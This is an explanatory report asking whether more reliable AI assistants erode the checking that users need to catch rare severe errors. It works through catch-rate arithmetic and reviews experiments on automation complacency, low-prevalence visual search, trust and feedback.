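# Does reliable AI assistance erode the user vigilance needed to catch its rare failures?

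## What does the claim say, and when would it be true?

AI assistants are programs that people ask, in ordinary language, to draft letters, summarise documents, write software or answer questions about law and medicine. Many now also work as agents, which take a goal, carry out a string of steps towards it (searching files, running code, filling in forms) and hand back finished work. Assistants still make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks the work before using it. An old worry about automation is that this safeguard weakens as the machine improves. People who seldom meet an error may stop looking for one, and may then miss the rare error that does great harm.

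*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) traces a version of this worry to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on how automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. Since then, more work has come to consist of reviewing. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, told the US securities regulator in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. The filing did not define a "contribution", as *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out, or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes. Machines are also taking over some of the reviewing. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to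 agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a service in which agents review and even approve code changes, though Anthropic warns that they may miss bugs. Anthropic sells Claude and uses it very heavily, so its practices are a better guide to where such work may be heading than to what most people do today.

### From fewer errors to a missed one

The suspected chain begins when a new version of an assistant makes fewer errors. Its users get less error feedback, meaning that they find something wrong less often. They come to expect errors less, so they check less, and when a serious error occurs, nobody catches it. Stein gives the popular form of the argument in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*: "The remaining errors slip through precisely because people have stopped checking". Stein adds that better reliability can make the effect worse. But the essay contains no measurements, and "worse" could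 mean several things, so the terms need defining first.

The error rate is the share of an assistant's outputs that contain an error. Reliability is one minus that share, so an assistant with an error rate of 1% is 99% reliable. The catch rate is the share of the assistant's errors that the user notices before acting on the output. An escaped error is one that the user does not notice, so it takes effect. An error is minor if it is easy to correct, and severe if its consequences are very harmful or irreversible.

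A user's vigilance is sustained attention to signs that something has gone wrong. It is a matter of conduct rather than attitude, and it shows in how much the user checks and notices. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats overreliance as something people do, such as accepting a wrong output or delegating what they should not, and distinguishes it from trust. A person can trust an assistant and still check its output, or distrust it and skip the check when short of time.

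Calibration is the match between how often a user expects the assistant to be wrong and how often it is wrong. Verification cost is the time and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes after thirty-four minutes. The other reads it once, approves it and finishes after six. Skipping the check saves twenty-eight minutes, which explains why most people have done the same at some point.

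Research on related problems supplies four more terms:

- Automation complacency is poorer detection of a malfunction when a machine is in charge of a task than when the person does the task by hand. Psychologists have studied it in experiments with automated systems.
- Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experts are not immune to it, as Gan and Gan note.
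- The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
- Risk compensation is a change towards riskier behaviour in response to a measure that makes an activity safer. The long dispute over whether seat belts make people drive less carefully is about risk compensation.

Automation complacency is defined by comparing having a machine with not having one, but the worry about AI assistants is mostly about how a better machine compares with a good one. A person might well be less alert with any assistant than with none, yet no less alert with a 99% reliable assistant than with a 90% reliable one.

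A user who expects fewer errors from a better assistant is right, and checking it less may be a sensible use of time. This does net harm only if the user cuts back on checking so much, or in the wrong places, that the missed errors outweigh the benefits of the better assistant.

### Three claims in one

"Reliable assistants make people miss errors" can mean any of the following:

1. The catch rate falls. Users notice a smaller share of the assistant's errors.
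2. Total escaped errors rise. More errors get through than before, even though the assistant makes fewer.
3. Escaped severe errors rise. More of the very costly errors get through, whatever happens to the rest.

An experimenter who plants errors in an assistant's output and counts how many the participants notice has measured the catch rate. That alone leaves open whether more errors would get through in total, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. A simple identity connects them:

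escaped errors per output = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Lijo uses the same formula for the rate at which defects get past a reviewer. The formula is true by definition if each output contains at most one error, which Lijo also assumes. A better assistant lowers the error rate, but a less vigilant user raises the share of errors missed, so whether more errors escape depends on which changes more.

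Suppose a company has an AI assistant draft 1,000 payments to suppliers each month, and a clerk approves them. At first the assistant gets 10% of them wrong and the clerk catches 95% of the errors, so 5 of the 100 wrong payments go through. The company then switches to a better assistant that gets only 1% wrong, and the clerk starts checking less carefully. If the clerk now catches 60% of the errors, 4 of the 10 wrong payments go through, slightly fewer than before. If the clerk catches only 40%, 6 go through, which is more than with the worse assistant.

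So the paradox is possible. How far would the catch rate have to fall? Write *c* for the old catch rate and *d* for the new one. After a tenfold fall in the error rate, total escapes rise only if

(1 − *d*) ÷ 10 > 1 − *c*, or equivalently 1 − *d* > 10 × (1 − *c*).

The share of errors the clerk now misses, 1 − *d*, is at most 1. The condition can therefore hold only if 1 − *c* is below one tenth, which means the clerk caught more than 90% of the old assistant's errors. If the clerk had caught only 80%, 20 errors a month would have escaped. The new assistant makes only 10 a month, so escaped errors would fall by half even if the clerk approved every payment unread.

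If the clerk's starting catch rate is above 90%, how far it must fall before total escapes rise depends heavily on where it started. From 95%, total escapes rise once the catch rate drops below 50%. From 99%, they rise once it drops below 90%, a much smaller fall. A smaller lapse is enough for more careful checkers because they were already stopping nearly everything. If the error rate only halves, total escapes can rise from any starting catch rate above 50%, though a user might also relax less after so small an improvement.

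Anyone who claims that total escapes will rise therefore needs to know how good the checking was beforehand, and the figures companies publish about their AI use may not help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 code changes a week for people to approve. That figure doesn't measure how closely people read the changes or how many errors escape.

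The clerk may not know how many errors are being missed either. With the old assistant, the clerk found 95 errors in 1,000 payments, close to the true number of 100. With the new one, at a catch rate of 40%, the clerk finds only 4 of 10. A clerk who judges the assistant by the errors found will estimate its error rate at 0.4% when it is really 1%, and so has a reason to check even less. Complaints from suppliers about wrong payments would correct the estimate, but nothing corrects it when a missed error surfaces years later or in another department.

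The example also holds the number of payments fixed, but in practice people use a better assistant more. If the company processed 1,500 payments a month with a 1% error rate and a 60% catch rate, 6 errors would escape, compared with 5 under the old arrangement. The clerk would be no less vigilant than at 1,000 payments. A fair test of the vigilance claim therefore compares escaped errors per output or keeps the number of outputs the same.

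### When severe errors stay as common as before

So far every error has counted the same. Now suppose that one of the errors each month is severe, such as a large, unrecoverable payment to a fraudster. Suppose too that the better assistant makes this error as often as the old one, and that the clerk catches it at the same rate as any other error.

| Per month | Old assistant, 95% caught | New assistant, 60% caught | New assistant, 40% caught |
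|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All escaped errors | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected severe errors that escape | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the old assistant, a severe error gets through about once in twenty months. With the new one, this happens about once in two and a half months if users catch 60% of errors, and more often if they catch 40%. At the 60% rate, fewer errors get through in total than with the old assistant, but severe ones get through eight times as often. A manager who tracked only the total would report an improvement.

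Whether it is one depends on prices. Compared with the old arrangement, the middle column has 1.35 fewer minor escapes a month and 0.35 more severe ones. The company loses more through escaped errors than before as soon as a severe error costs about four times as much as a minor one, and an irrecoverable payment would cost far more than that. (The sum leaves out the hours the clerk saves by checking less and by having fewer errors to correct, which could be worth a good deal.)

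This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that severe errors did not become rarer. The clerk misses 5% of errors in the first column and 40% in the middle one, so fewer severe errors would escape only if they became more than eight times rarer. If they became ten times rarer, as the other errors did, 0.04 a month would escape, slightly fewer than at the start. The answer therefore depends largely on whether the improvements that remove an assistant's minor errors also remove its severe ones.

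There is no general reason to expect serious failures to fall at the same rate as average errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of AI systems as "jagged" because they do well at some difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. The average error rate could fall while some serious failures persist, or it could fall because developers fixed the worst failures first. The assumption that users catch serious and minor errors equally often could also be wrong in either direction. A payment with three extra zeros is easier to spot than a misspelt name, while a well-forged invoice is harder.

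### Not looking, not seeing, not knowing

Different failures can produce the same catch rate. Gan and Gan distinguish experts who have lost track of what is going on, reviewers who defer to the machine, and reviewers whose skill has faded. For work with AI assistants, a slightly different division is more useful because it follows what happens to a single error: the user did not look, looked but did not notice the error, or lacked the skill to judge it.

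A clerk might approve a payment without opening the invoice, and the obvious reason is that checking takes effort. To check a code change properly, a reviewer has to read it, work out what it was meant to do and run the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says this "costs far more than clicking approve". If the harm from a missed bug seems far off, even a conscientious reviewer has reason to skim.

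The volume of output can have the same result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff, estimates that even non-technical employees would need an average of half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights how much this varies by department: reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. Since a week has only 168 hours, most of the engineering and research output would go unread even if everyone stayed attentive. But checking what matters in the output is a different task from reading all of it, and automated tests can do part of the checking.

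A clerk may also look without seeing, opening the invoice and comparing it with the payment but missing two swapped digits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who reviewed the record of the agent's steps missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Catch rates therefore have to be measured, not inferred from users' confidence or the fact that they looked. The low-prevalence effect is also a case of looking without seeing, since it concerns people who search and still miss what is there.

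Finally, the clerk may read everything carefully but not know that this supplier's invoices need a different tax treatment. Some users never had the skill to spot such errors. Stein's examples include a small business owner who cannot follow the formulas an assistant has put into a spreadsheet, and so cannot tell a wrong formula from a right one. Others lost the skill through lack of practice, which is the case that concerns Gan and Gan. A team can also choose to give up some of its knowledge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports a claim by the team behind Anthropic's coding tool that none of its members keeps a complete picture of the code. That need not be a loss of skill, since a reviewer can often judge one change without knowing the whole program, but it does limit which errors a reviewer could recognise.

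The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. If a manager warns that a batch contains a fraud, a clerk who has stopped opening invoices can start again the same day. The warning is much less help to a clerk who never learned the tax rule.

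## Do people who watch reliable machines miss more of their failures?

Psychologists began studying this question decades before current AI assistants existed, mostly with flight simulations on desktop computers. In a typical experiment, a machine takes over one job, such as correcting engine faults, and occasionally fails to do it. The participant is supposed to notice the failure, which is analogous to an AI assistant's error, and step in. The participants' catch rate is the share of failures they notice in time.

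### The 1993 experiment

Most later work builds on *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Across two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of simulated flight. In the main experiment, participants had to steer with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks and monitor a set of engine gauges, all on the same screen at the same time. Only the gauge task was automated. When a gauge strayed to an abnormal value, software was meant to correct it, and participants had to step in if it didn't.

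The routine dealt with about 88% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and a little over half for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, a large gap had opened between people whose automation stayed at one level, who caught 33% of its failures, and those whose automation kept changing, who caught 82%.

The gap is between constant and varying automation, so it doesn't prove that reliable machines make people careless. Within the constant groups, there was no statistically significant difference in monitoring between people whose machine missed nearly half of the malfunctions and people whose machine missed one in eight. The groups were small enough that a real difference could have gone undetected, so the result doesn't show that reliability is irrelevant either.

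When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures at every level of reliability. They could therefore see the failures, and their misses in the main experiment depended on having something else on the screen to attend to.

### A replication, and a sum

Eleven years later, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) recreated the experiment and added an eye tracker in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They gave 24 people the same three tasks, with six people in each condition. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the automation corrected 14 at its high reliability level and 9 at its low one. Participants had ten seconds to catch a failure before the gauge reset itself, and nobody told them when they missed one.

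This time reliability did matter. Of the four groups, the one with constant, highly reliable automation caught the smallest share of failures, while the one with constant, unreliable automation did about as well as the groups whose automation varied. Bagheri and Jamieson were perplexed by the contrast with the 1993 result and suspected a difference in procedure that was missing from the published description. In both experiments, people monitored automation badly when its reliability was constant and fairly high, but the results differed when it was constant and low. A larger experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh, with 120 participants who were not pilots, again found more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

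People's tendency to miss rare events can't alone explain the result. In the replication, the varying automation was at its high reliability level half the time. During those blocks both groups faced two failures in ten minutes, and the people with varying automation still caught more of them. A recent period of more frequent failures seems to have kept them watching.

The table applies the 1993 catch rates to the replication's schedule to estimate roughly how many failures were missed in total, which neither study was designed to measure. The 33% catch rate is for both constant groups combined.

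| Automation | Failures per ten minutes | Catch rate | Failures missed per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 | 33% | 4.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 4.5 on average | 82% | 0.8 |

Of the two constant machines, the more reliable one comes out far ahead. But the alternating machine failed more than twice as often as the highly reliable one, and fewer of its failures got through. So a machine with fewer failures can leave more of them uncaught, at least in a laboratory and when the worse machine is also the more changeable one. (The comparison between the constant machines would turn round too if people caught more than about 81% of the low-reliability machine's failures. That group did much better in the replication than in 1993.)

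Few employers would adopt the alternating machine because of this result, since its users had to correct nearly four malfunctions by hand every ten minutes. The failures were also all alike, and missing one only lowered the participant's score, so the experiment did not test whether people catch severe errors.

### When failures become very rare

Nobody would fly with an engine monitor that overlooks one fault in eight. Later experimenters therefore moved towards machines that almost always work.

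In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman gave participants a 30-minute session with only one failure. About half noticed it when automation handled the gauges and they had other tasks. Most noticed it when they monitored the gauges by hand or had nothing else to do. Fewer people caught a failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, so detection seemed to depend on how long they had spent with a working machine as well as on whether they had one.

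In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied the reliability of the automation and found that people caught more of its failures when it was less reliable. Yet even with the least reliable automation, their catch rate was lower than that of people who did the job by hand. Far fewer experiments have measured the effect of reliability than the effect of having automation at all.

The most direct evidence that people miss more failures when machines are highly reliable comes from Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays. As the automation became more reliable, they trusted it more and monitored it less well, and their monitoring was severely impaired at realistic levels of reliability. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people would catch a single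 failure over three sessions, and found that performance worsened with experience of the system. This matters because most laboratory participants have used the machine for an hour or two, whereas people at work may have used it for years. Monitoring was poorest on the displays that demanded the most thought. Bailey's 2004 dissertation on the same research, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports that performance on these displays kept falling with experience.

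The pattern appears in driving as well as in monitoring gauges. In 1999, De Waard and colleagues put people in a simulated car that controlled its own speed and distance. At one point the system failed to keep a safe gap and the driver had to take over, but only about half did.

In a more recent experiment, *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for forty minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, missing one target and raising one false alarm. The miss was caught by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. A false alarm puts something on the screen for participants to disagree with, but when the automation misses a target, they have to notice that it failed to respond.

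The experiment did not include a less reliable系统 for comparison, so the 34% catch rate doesn't show how much the machine's reliability contributed to the oversights. Some people might have overlooked the same target with a poor machine, or with none. When the near-perfect machine makes one miss and users have a 34% chance of catching it, 0.66 misses get through on average. For that machine to be the more dangerous one, users of a machine that made ten misses would have to catch more than 93% of them.

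In the laboratory, participants who missed the system's mistakes ended up trusting it more, and those who caught them ended up trusting it less. The clerk in the payments example has the same problem.

People's expectations of a machine's reliability affect how well they catch its failures, apart from their experience with it. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) simulated air traffic control with automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed exactly one. The only difference was how reliable the instructions had led participants to expect the automation to be. Participants were better at catching the failure when it happened while they expected low reliability. Because their experience up to that point was the same, this is unusually clean evidence that expecting few errors lowers the catch rate. The effect can therefore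 depend on what users are told, and users of a new system are often told that it is very good.

### Results that point the other way

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, tested reliability directly and found that it had little effect on how often people caught the automation's failures. Their 96 participants watched several automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants caught a smaller share of failures when their workload was high, and they failed to catch the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

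This experiment is large by the standards of the field, and it counts against the idea that people steadily relax as a machine improves. But each participant saw all three displays at once, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form one level of trust for the whole system. If so, participants watched the 95% display as closely as they did because the 70% display was there too. The result is therefore weak evidence about someone whose whole system improves from 70% to 95%, since that person would no longer have a less reliable display to keep them alert.

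An older null result is harder to attribute to the study's design. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people look for conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People with the aid were slower to respond to the first failure, but overall they monitored as well as those without it. One would expect complacency in these conditions, since the task was long and dull and the aid nearly always worked.

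Parasuraman and his colleagues thought the explanation was that Thackray and Touchstone's participants had only one task, so they gave their own participants three. Someone with no other work can keep looking at the radar screen without neglecting anything, but for someone who is also steering, each glance at the gauges takes a little attention away from the aircraft. The near-perfect monitoring in the single-task version of the 1993 experiment and the effect of workload that Foroughi and colleagues found both fit this explanation.

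The findings on driving are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that in some earlier studies drivers looked away from the road much more once the automation was on, and in others they did not.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were students or other novices, but Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found a similar pattern in 1994 when they tested experienced pilots on the multi-task simulation. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts. The aid helped them while it worked, but when it failed to flag a conflict, they were less likely to spot the conflict than when they worked without the aid.

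Some professionals keep using a machine that is visibly failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments by Riley in which participants could do a simple sorting task themselves or leave it to an automated system. A third of the pilots who took part kept using the system the whole time it was failing. But they chose to rely on it, which is different from not noticing that it had gone wrong.

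Gawron also describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the leading problem, most often caused by distraction from another task. Gawron gives the example of the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. Incident and accident reports can't be used to calculate the share of failures that crews catch, because nobody counts the flights on which the crew noticed a failure in time, but they suggest that competing tasks affect monitoring outside the laboratory too.

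### Where people look

If people miss failures because they have stopped looking, their eye movements should show it. The 1993 experimenters had only informal video observation and saw no systematic difference between the groups. The replication used an eye tracker and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation left longer gaps between looks at the gauges than anyone else. Longer gaps were associated with lower catch rates (a correlation of −0.57).

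However, the gaps in that group grew only over the first three blocks, and from the fourth block they shrank towards those of the other groups. If the reliable machine had been making people complacent, they should have looked less and less often. Bagheri and Jamieson took this pattern as evidence against complacency, and pointed out that the catch rates alone would not have revealed it.

Looking at a display is also not enough to ensure that people catch its failures. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid them, and the poor monitoring persisted. Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the steering task that same year and found much the same. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens saw something similar with real cockpit displays in 2007, when they tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747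 simulator. The pilots often failed to check what the automation was doing, and in other cases they looked at the indicator but did not take in what it meant for the aircraft.

So laboratory studies have found both of the first two failures from the previous section, not looking and not seeing. In the near-perfect automation study, the people who caught the automation's failures looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often, so a brief glance was not enough to check it.

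### What people say about trust

The measurements only partly support a common account of complacency, in which people stop monitoring a reliable machine because they come to trust it. In the Toronto replication, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the reliability conditions, even though catch rates did. With so few participants, the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of the size in question, so this is weak evidence of no difference. Individuals who trusted the automation more tended to catch fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.39. That correlation leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained and is based on repeated ratings by the same 24 people.

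The kind of trust also matters. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who rated the automation's performance more highly looked at it less often. It found no such link for trust based on how the automation worked or on what its designers intended.

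Even the link between trust and missed failures could run in either direction. People who trust a machine may miss more of its failures, but people who miss failures also have less reason to distrust it, as the near-perfect automation study found. The experiment by Bowden and colleagues is more informative here because it changed people's expectations and then measured what they caught.

Researchers have also tried to identify complacent people in advance with a 20-item questionnaire about attitudes to automation. Gawron reports a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students took it. High scorers were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at steering, which was not automated. Scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The automation questionnaire may be identifying people who are inattentive in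 general.

### Is complacency an explanation at all?

Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a "folk model", a familiar label that stands in for an explanation. When a crew misses a failure, investigators say it was complacent and cite the missed failure as evidence. Such an account can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't break the behaviour down into anything a researcher could measure. Definitions in use at the time supported their criticism. The US incident-reporting system, as Gawron quotes it, defines complacency as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance", but flight recorder data can't show whether a crew was self-satisfied.

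Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that complacency and related concepts are based on a large body of experiments and can be used to make predictions that could fail. Moray had raised a narrower objection, which Bagheri and Jamieson take up, that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency because even someone who divides attention perfectly among several tasks will miss some failures. It can be rational to look only rarely at a machine that seldom fails, so to show that people monitor too little, an experimenter has to say how much monitoring would be right, and very few have done so.

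Dekker and Hollnagel's argument is a strong objection to complacency as a diagnosis, particularly after an accident, when the diagnosis tends to become a way of blaming the operator. It doesn't change the measured differences in catch rates, which hold whether people were smug, busy or sensibly economical with their attention. When "complacency" refers only to such a difference, it implies nothing about anyone's state of mind.

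### Gains on ordinary days, losses on bad ones

A catch rate also doesn't measure how much the machine helps when it works. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine both the benefits and the losses. It ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people did worse when the automation failed and had a poorer grasp of the situation. These losses were greatest once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

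This concerns the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, although it is sometimes cited as evidence about reliability. Either can change without the other. The distinction matters for AI assistants because moving from a chatbot to an agent increases the degree of automation and often coincides with better reliability. If users then catch fewer errors, either change could be responsible.

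The meta-analysis also does not show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. That depends on how often the machines fail, and the experimenters set that rate themselves.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) is about people in simulated air traffic control who have a simpler aid alongside a more powerful one. The simpler aid could help if it keeps working when the powerful one fails, but could do harm if both fail together. Two AI systems built on the same model might well fail together.

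These findings may not fully carry over to skilled people in complicated workplaces. Jamieson, who ran the Toronto replication, and Skraaning question whether such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. When they studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, they did not find the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails. A control-room crew's procedures, alarms, colleagues and years of training could each help catch a failure that one person at a desktop simulator would miss, but many people who use an AI assistant have none of these safeguards.

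## Do small errors keep people ready for serious ones?

The old assistant in the payments example made about a hundred errors a month for the clerk to find. Even if nearly all of them were trivial, the clerk had to open invoices to find them, and so was already checking when the payment to a fraudster came up. A better assistant removes the trivial errors, so the clerk has much less reason to check.

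The idea that small errors keep people ready for serious ones depends on two assumptions. The first is that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for this, mostly from experiments in which people search pictures. The second is that encountering one kind of error keeps people alert to other kinds. There is much less evidence on this, and most of it is against the assumption.

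### Rare targets are easier to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in cluttered pictures a little like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This experiment made the low-prevalence effect well known, where prevalence is the share of pictures that contain a target.

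The catch rate fell from 93% with 500 targets per 1,000 pictures to 70% with 10. Misses per 1,000 pictures therefore fell from 35 to 3. The experiment supports the claim that people catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, but its numbers count against the claim that more targets get through.

Professionals show the effect too. Radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a batch where cancer was common. (The medical evidence isn't unanimous. In 2003 Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately image readers detected disease.)

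### Why people miss them

Wolfe and colleagues thought that people were stopping too soon. After searching dozens of pictures with no target, a person gives up on each new picture faster, and eventually gives up on one before finding the target in it.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people miss rare targets because they press the wrong key, not because they fail to see them. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of the participants could press a key during the next picture to take back their last answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference small enough to be chance. The group with the key initially made nearly as many mistakes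 as the other group, but noticed and corrected many of them. In those cases, they had seen the tool but pressed "absent" because it had been the right answer for so long.

The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and only twenty tools per person in the rarest condition. Later work hasn't supported its result well. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, list two later attempts in which a correction key did not remove the effect, and note that Mitroff later reported the effect too. Slips of the hand probably explain some misses in fast, repetitive tasks, where people answer every few seconds, but they can't be the main explanation.

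People also seem to demand more evidence before they report a target. Psychologists separate this from poor eyesight or attention with two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, written *c*, measures how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes". Both come from the hit rate (the share of targets reported) and the false alarm rate (the share of target-free pictures in which the person reports a target):

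*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, people caught 90% of tools when tools were common and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the other pictures. When tools were rare, they caught 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a sensitivity of about 3.7 both times, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.4. People could tell a hammer from a toy as well as ever, but they had become much more reluctant to say they had found a tool.

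That reluctance is reasonable when targets are rare, because a doubtful shape is then more likely to be nothing. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and people don't allow for the difference.

A more recent explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of misses.

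If that is right, the low-prevalence effect is mostly a failure of vigilance in the everyday sense. But Dewis and colleagues don't say that mind wandering explains the whole effect, and they found it clearly more common at low prevalence only when the display had contained a target. Participants couldn't know in advance which displays contained one, so their answers may partly reflect how the search had just gone. Someone who has just found a T is likely to say, truthfully, that they were thinking about the task.

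### Very rare targets, in a game full of common ones

Few laboratories can study targets that appear once in a thousand searches, because a participant would have to search for days. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) instead analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of luggage. The rate at which players caught an item was close to a logarithmic function of how often it appeared, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the catch rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

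The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players caught 92% of prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Of the 78 prohibited items, 30 were in the rarer group.

The game tests the claim about AI assistants better than most laboratory experiments do, because its players often had something to find. Half of the bags contained a prohibited item. If frequent small finds kept people ready for anything, these players should have caught the rare items, but they missed most of them despite constant practice at catching water bottles and scissors. In Smithsonian magazine's *It’s Relatively Easy to Spot Water Bottles in Airport Scanners*, Mitroff says of the result, "This isn't a matter of overall vigilance".

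The low figure may have other causes. The game's designers chose which items would be rare, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to see. Players may also have had little idea what a rare item looked like, which is a lack of knowledge more than of alertness. Users of AI assistants can have the same problem, since someone who has never seen a fabricated court case may not know to look for one.

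The game also comes closer than the 2005 experiment to showing a rise in total misses. If an item is in 1% of bags and players catch it 92% of the time, they miss it 0.8 times per 1,000 bags. If an item is in 0.15% of bags and they catch it 27% of the time, they miss it 1.1 times. This calculation probably overstates misses of the rarer item, because it applies the average catch rate for a whole group to an item at the very edge of that group. Still, it suggests that a steep enough drop in the catch rate could cancel the benefit of rarity.

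### Feedback can teach people that targets are rare

When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing there. Learning about a miss can lead people to try harder, but they seldom get that kind of feedback.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran the same search for a T among Ls with and without feedback. In one experiment, 106 people learned after every display whether they had been right. They missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did, and gave up sooner on displays without a target. In the other, 98 people got no feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses or search times, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

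That last result resembles something that Levari and colleagues reported in 2018. They showed people coloured dots one at a time and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Without feedback, someone who hasn't seen a target for a while may suspect that they are missing some, and start to count doubtful cases. Feedback removes the suspicion. (A prevalence of 20% is hardly rare, so Cox's result may not hold at 1%.)

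People can learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants still missed more targets when targets were rare, but a message on the screen before each set of pictures told them how common targets would be. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback either, and their participants also missed more of the rare targets. Perhaps the target, a T, was easy enough to recognise that people could work out for themselves how rarely it appeared.

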